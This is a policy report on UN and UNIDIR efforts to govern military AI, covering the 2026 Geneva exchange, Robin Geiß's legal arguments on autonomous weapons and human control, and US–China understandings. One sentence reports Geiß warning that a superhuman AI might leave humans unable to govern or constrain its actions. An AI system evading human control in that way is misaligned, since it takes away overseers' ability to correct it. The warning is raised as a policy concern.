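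The exchange could not bind anyone, so the objection was presumably to what it might lead to. The change of administration in Washington in January 2025 probably explains the reversal better than anything in the text. In 2026 the United States also opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission. The Commission includes all member states and works by consensus, and it could then meet only informally.

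Russia gave different reasons, calling the REAIM process "destructive" and an attempt by a small group of countries to impose ready-made solutions. But it was willing to discuss military AI at the UN if every decision required consensus and all the major powers took part.

### The Geneva exchange of June 2026

The exchange took place on 15–17 June 2026. It was the first meeting of its kind under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The United States did not attend, though its forces came up in the discussion. They had used the Maven Smart System, software that helps identify targets, during the airstrikes on Iran earlier that year.

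Over thirteen sessions, delegates discussed subjects ranging from basic terminology to procurement, nuclear weapons and cyber operations. India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that responsibility for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. He also urged fair access to AI for developing countries.

UNODA's programme, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (2026), lists two UNIDIR staff members as speakers. Afina was one of three speakers on current trends, alongside a researcher from the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy and a director of the Turkish company Havelsan. Persi Paoli was the only listed speaker in the session on existing and proposed norms. This was perhaps UNIDIR's best opportunity in the whole process, because one of its experts could set out the options before delegates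 debated them. Geiß is not listed as a speaker.

The options ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Just Security reported that most states wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and that many favoured a working group with a limited set of topics. China also supported a new process.

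Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026), an account by participants, says there was general agreement only on the need for further exchanges. The participants also noticed that delegates still treated military AI as largely separate from the wider debate on AI. The Assembly had made the same separation in its 2024 resolution, which excluded civilian AI.

### The 2026 resolution and UNIDIR's new centre

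The sponsors then faced a problem of timing, because the First Committee would vote in the autumn, before the review conference in November decided what happened to the expert group on autonomous weapons. Some states wanted to know the outcome before they committed to another forum. Diplomats were also tired of working groups, after recent ones on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons.

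The Netherlands and South Korea went ahead with a third resolution. The Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* announced its adoption in early November 2026. This must have been the First Committee's vote, since the full Assembly usually votes in December. The announcement lists "structured dialogue" among the resolution's subjects, which suggests the sponsors chose more organised talks over a mandate to negotiate rules. It also lists UNIDIR, but that doesn't necessarily mean the resolution gives the institute a role. Later that month, the review conference extended the separate talks on autonomous weapons to 2028, the Associated Press reported.

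On 17 June, the last day of the Geneva exchange, UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security for research, training and dialogue. UNIDIR held its second Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics over the next two days, so delegates to the exchange could stay in Geneva for it. The centre gives governments somewhere to continue the discussion between official meetings, though it can't take decisions for them.

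Geiß presented the next steps at a UN press conference on 20 October, while the First Committee was in session. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the centre was about to open a forum on military AI for participants from "every relevant sector". The article called it the first international forum for key players, although the REAIM summits had brought governments and companies together since 2023. It also described Geiß as vague about what the forum would do.

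The plan for industry was more concrete. UNIDIR is writing voluntary guidelines for companies that develop military AI and had scheduled consultations that week with defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors. Although states have no obligation to use them, the guidelines could give diplomats something practical to discuss, because companies make many of the design and testing decisions that states have debated since 2024.

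Geiß also said that all five major nuclear powers had funded UNIDIR. The American government was therefore helping to fund the institute in the same year that it stayed away from the UN's talks on military AI.

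## What Geiß says about treaties, human control and the next steps

Geiß wrote about rules for autonomous weapons for years before he took over UNIDIR. In his recorded statements as director, he says little about the Assembly's resolutions. The fullest press report of his views on what should come next covers a lecture he gave in Beijing in June 2026.

### His legal argument before UNIDIR

In 2015 Geiß wrote a policy study on autonomous weapons and international law for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation, and included recommendations to the German government. Two years later he and Henning Lahmann published a chapter on whether these weapons were, in the words of its title, "a paradigm shift for the law of armed conflict".

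The University of Glasgow summarizes this work in *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research. The university wrote it to show Geiß's influence, so praise such as "pathfinding" may be exaggerated, but it had less reason to misstate his arguments.

Geiß found existing law unclear on three points, according to the case study:

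- **Testing.** Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. This is difficult if the weapon's behaviour depends on what it meets in the field.
- **The division of work between people and machines.** Geiß treated this partly as a matter of human dignity.
- **Meaningful human control.** States used the phrase without settling what it required.

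In the German abstract of a Berlin talk, printed in HIIG's *ReferentInnen* (2019), he also asked whether humanitarian law still fits once machines take part in fighting on their own. He doubted that 20th-century treaties still reflect the ethical concerns, which would mean that a weapon could obey every existing rule and still be unacceptable.

Geiß's work tied human control to a weapon's "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. A drone that only steers itself would raise few objections on this view. In 2019 he briefed a Norwegian government committee on which autonomous weapons should be prohibited. The committee was reviewing the ethical guidelines of Norway's state pension fund, worth about $1 trillion. A member of the fund's Council on Ethics told the university that his research and briefing "heavily informed" the definition of the weapons the fund would no longer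 invest in. The case study doesn't settle how closely a person must supervise each attack.

Geiß considered the responsibility of states as well as individuals for harm. He spoke about "risk management and state responsibility" at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in April 2016. Convicting a commander of a war crime usually requires proof of intent or knowledge, which is hard to establish when a weapon does something nobody expected. A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. The Red Cross's chief legal officer credited Geiß with helping to turn the debate towards due diligence, the care a state must take to prevent harm.

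A paper from GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, is more pessimistic. It argues that humanitarian law cannot assign responsibility for unlawful acts by these weapons because no single actor understands or controls the system well enough. This is a good objection to relying on prosecutions, but it is weaker against holding the state responsible, since the state chose to deploy the weapon.

The German foreign ministry commissioned Geiß to edit a collection of expert statements and sent it to all 124 members of the Convention in 2017. According to the university, Germany's position at the time was that a ban would be effective only if the countries developing the weapons joined it. Geiß used much the same reasoning in his later remarks in Beijing.

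He also made the case to the German public, in a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* article in June 2014 and a Deutschlandfunk Kultur radio interview in August 2015. According to the university, his media work focused on human dignity and meaningful human control.

### His statements as director

In the September 2021 interview with Genève internationale, Geiß didn't mention autonomous weapons. When asked about global governance in 20 or 30 years, he said Guterres's call for solidarity and for including civil society, companies and young people "really encapsulates my own thinking".

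The United Nations' *First Committee 24th meeting* (2023) records Geiß's speech to the committee on 26 October 2023, six days before it approved its first draft resolution on autonomous weapons. Geiß didn't mention the draft or autonomous weapons. He said that UNIDIR was "investing in significantly" more work on AI and named responsible military AI among its priorities for 2024. He also spent a good part of his ten minutes on the institute's funding.

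The omission isn't very surprising, because the committee had asked Geiß to report on UNIDIR's activities. He also had a reason to stay out of the vote, since taking sides on a contested draft would make it harder for UNIDIR to perform the "critical bridge-building function" he told the delegates it could perform. Governments on both sides of that vote were among UNIDIR's donors.

Geiß briefed the Security Council on 21 October 2024, five days after the first draft on military AI reached the First Committee. According to UNIDIR's summary (2024), he spoke about quantum computing and artificial general intelligence, AI that could work across a range of tasks as people do. He warned that if such a system surpassed human intelligence, "humans might lose the ability to govern or constrain its actions". He proposed that the Council consider yearly briefings on scientific developments, with expert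 advice from UNIDIR. Neither of the Assembly's resolutions appears in the summary.

In the same briefing he complained that "media hype often surpasses solid scientific understanding" in science and technology. This is consistent with his suggestion in Beijing that scientists should define the limits on military AI.

UNIDIR's texts are more direct about the Assembly than Geiß is. The web page for UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* describes resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 as milestones that "mark a shift toward implementation", which is a generous reading because neither resolution is binding. In UNIDIR's announcement of the conference, Geiß said only that diverse perspectives are essential to understanding risks and strengthening cooperation.

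UNIDIR's work on voluntary measures includes its guidelines for companies, the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026). *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines what military AI talks could learn from the UN's norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Neither of these UNIDIR publications shows what Geiß thinks about a treaty.

### The Tsinghua lecture of 30 June 2026

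Two weeks after the Geneva exchange on military AI, Geiß spoke at Tsinghua University in Beijing on "Artificial Intelligence at the Crossroads of Peace and Security: A Multilateral Vision". Nearly 100 students and staff attended, according to *Dr. Robin Geiss Delivers Lecture at Tsinghua Global Vision Lecture* (2026) by the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which helped to organise the event.

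Yang (2026) reported the lecture for the *South China Morning Post* in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*. Geiß told the audience that "machine warfare is coming" and that autonomous weapons and a much faster pace of battle were reshaping military operations. He called the security environment "dangerous", citing pressure to spread weapons, international tension, too little discussion between the superpowers about nuclear weapons, and AI "destabilising the entire system".

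He conceded that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current political climate. But he saw broad agreement on three principles:

1. International humanitarian law must apply to AI weapons.
2. Humans must keep control over the use of force.
3. Nuclear command and control should stay strictly outside the reach of AI.

Geiß suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, to prevent an unintended crisis. He said that if he could make a wish, it would be for the United States and China to address this. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, said those two countries should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe.

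In CISS's more conventional account, Geiß calls for multilateralism, better rules, coordination between governments and industry, and human control throughout a system's life cycle. Neither this account nor UNIDIR's report on his trip (2026) mentions the moratorium or his doubt about a convention. UNIDIR's report focuses on his meetings with Chinese officials, a partnership agreement with Tsinghua and visits to two AI companies. The moratorium therefore looks like Geiß's own idea, which he raised in a lecture, rather than an institutional proposal.

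The next day Geiß briefed Chinese experts on the Geneva exchange at a seminar that CISS (2026) hosted. He also recommended priorities for future dialogue, though CISS doesn't list them.

### Do the resolutions support his three points?

The Assembly's texts support the first point best, because states affirmed in both resolutions that international law applies. On military AI, they limited this to matters the law governs. The Dutch government made a similar qualification in its 2025 statement *UNGA 1C80*, which calls for AI that complies with "applicable" international law. But participants at the Beijing seminar were still discussing whether humanitarian law gives enough guidance and whether Article 36 reviews cover autonomous weapons.

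The second point has less support in the resolutions, neither of which includes a rule on human control. Many states stressed human control in their replies to both calls for views, so Geiß could fairly describe broad political support for it.

The third point goes beyond what states have accepted. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command. Even that text "doesn't necessarily preclude" integrating AI into nuclear command systems, as Reaching Critical Will, a campaign group that supported the draft, conceded in its *First Committee Monitor*.

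The nuclear powers have been more willing to accept that a human makes the final decision, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed in 2024. A government could honour that pledge and still use AI to analyse missile warnings, which would put AI inside nuclear command and control. Yang paraphrased the three principles, so Geiß may have worded this one more carefully than the article suggests.

### What a technical threshold would need

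Neither published account of the lecture gives an example of a threshold. A workable threshold would need a property that both sides can measure, a way to check it and an agreed consequence for crossing it.

Geiß's proposal would still leave governments with the most political decisions, such as how long a weapon may search for human targets without contact with an operator. Engineers could measure this time on a test range, and scientists could advise on how the risk of error grows with it, but they could not settle whether the limit should be ten minutes or ten hours. That depends on how much risk governments are prepared to accept and what military advantage they would give up.

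Checking compliance would be harder, because two drones can look identical but run different software, and an army could lift the time limit with an update after the inspectors have left. At the 2019 Berlin event where Geiß spoke, the physicist Jürgen Altmann suggested secure recording of the data from remotely controlled attacks, according to HIIG's programme. Such records could help show that a person had directed an attack, but not what the weapon could do with nobody in control, which a limit on capabilities would have to cover.

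In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. Unlike an atmospheric test, a change in a weapon's software gives off no signal that a rival could detect from abroad.

A moratorium as the consequence implies that both sides stop, but leaves open for how long and what happens if one suspects the other of continuing. A modest version could require each government to notify the other and hold talks before it deploys a system beyond the threshold. This would be easier to accept than a halt to development, but would restrain less. The audience at Tsinghua raised verification with Geiß, but CISS doesn't record his answer.

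China may be a difficult partner for the stronger version. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that Beijing would regard any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it distrusts. The paper attributes that distrust partly to China never having gone through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The test ban and the hotline between Washington and Moscow followed that crisis within nine months.

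### Dialogue or a binding treaty

Geiß's doubt that a convention is realistic is compatible with Guterres's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Geiß was talking about AI in warfare generally, while Guterres wanted a treaty on a much narrower subject that states had discussed for years.

But Geiß's reason, the state of relations between the major powers, counts against both. The outcome of the November 2026 review conference suggests his pessimism would have been reasonable for autonomous weapons too. In his reported remarks, he neither repeated nor rejected Guterres's call.

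Campaigners object that more dialogue and voluntary norms delay binding law. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch (2024) said after the vote on resolution 79/62 that states now had to "move from talking about this challenge to negotiating a new treaty". GIGA's paper calls existing voluntary measures "clearly insufficient" and warns that without treaty obligations and verification, armies will entrench weapons that cannot comply with the law. In its October statement to the First Committee, Stop Killer Robots (2024) cited reports of Israel's use of military AI in Gaza as evidence that the harm had already begun.

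None of them was answering Geiß, and he doesn't appear to have replied to the objection in public. His remarks in Beijing imply a partial answer, which is that dialogue isn't blocking a convention because the major powers would refuse one anyway. Human Rights Watch itself gives this some support by attributing the lack of a negotiating mandate in resolution 79/62 to vigorous opposition from a small number of states, notably the United States.

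An article in Asia Times responds to this kind of realism by arguing that binding rules become inevitable "because they are absolutely necessary". That doesn't follow, since governments often fail to agree on necessary things. The article is more persuasive when it argues that an adversary's conduct doesn't release a state from its own obligations under humanitarian law. States that want stricter rules could adopt them among themselves, as long as they accept that the main military powers may not join.

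The campaigners' objection is strong for autonomous weapons, because states already have a text to negotiate from and most of them want to negotiate. It is weaker for military AI in general, because there is no draft treaty for dialogue to delay and states don't yet agree on what one should cover.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Part of what Geiß wanted happened within five months. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The lecture probably had little to do with this. Trump had already said in May that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*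 (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

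Xi urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI. According to the summary of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

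Bessent's version is close to Geiß's second principle but narrower. A general who approves an air campaign is "involved" in it, even if software then picks every target. The understanding covers only "major" operations, so smaller attacks would fall outside it. "Major" is a threshold of sorts, but nobody has defined it or said how either country would check the other's compliance.

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons may be the model. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes it as parallel restraint. Each side already wanted humans to decide on nuclear use, and they negotiated only when and where to say so. Such a declaration is easy to make because neither government gives anything up. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called for American AI laboratories to keep their lead. The moratorium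 Geiß proposed would limit that competition, and neither government has publicly taken it up.
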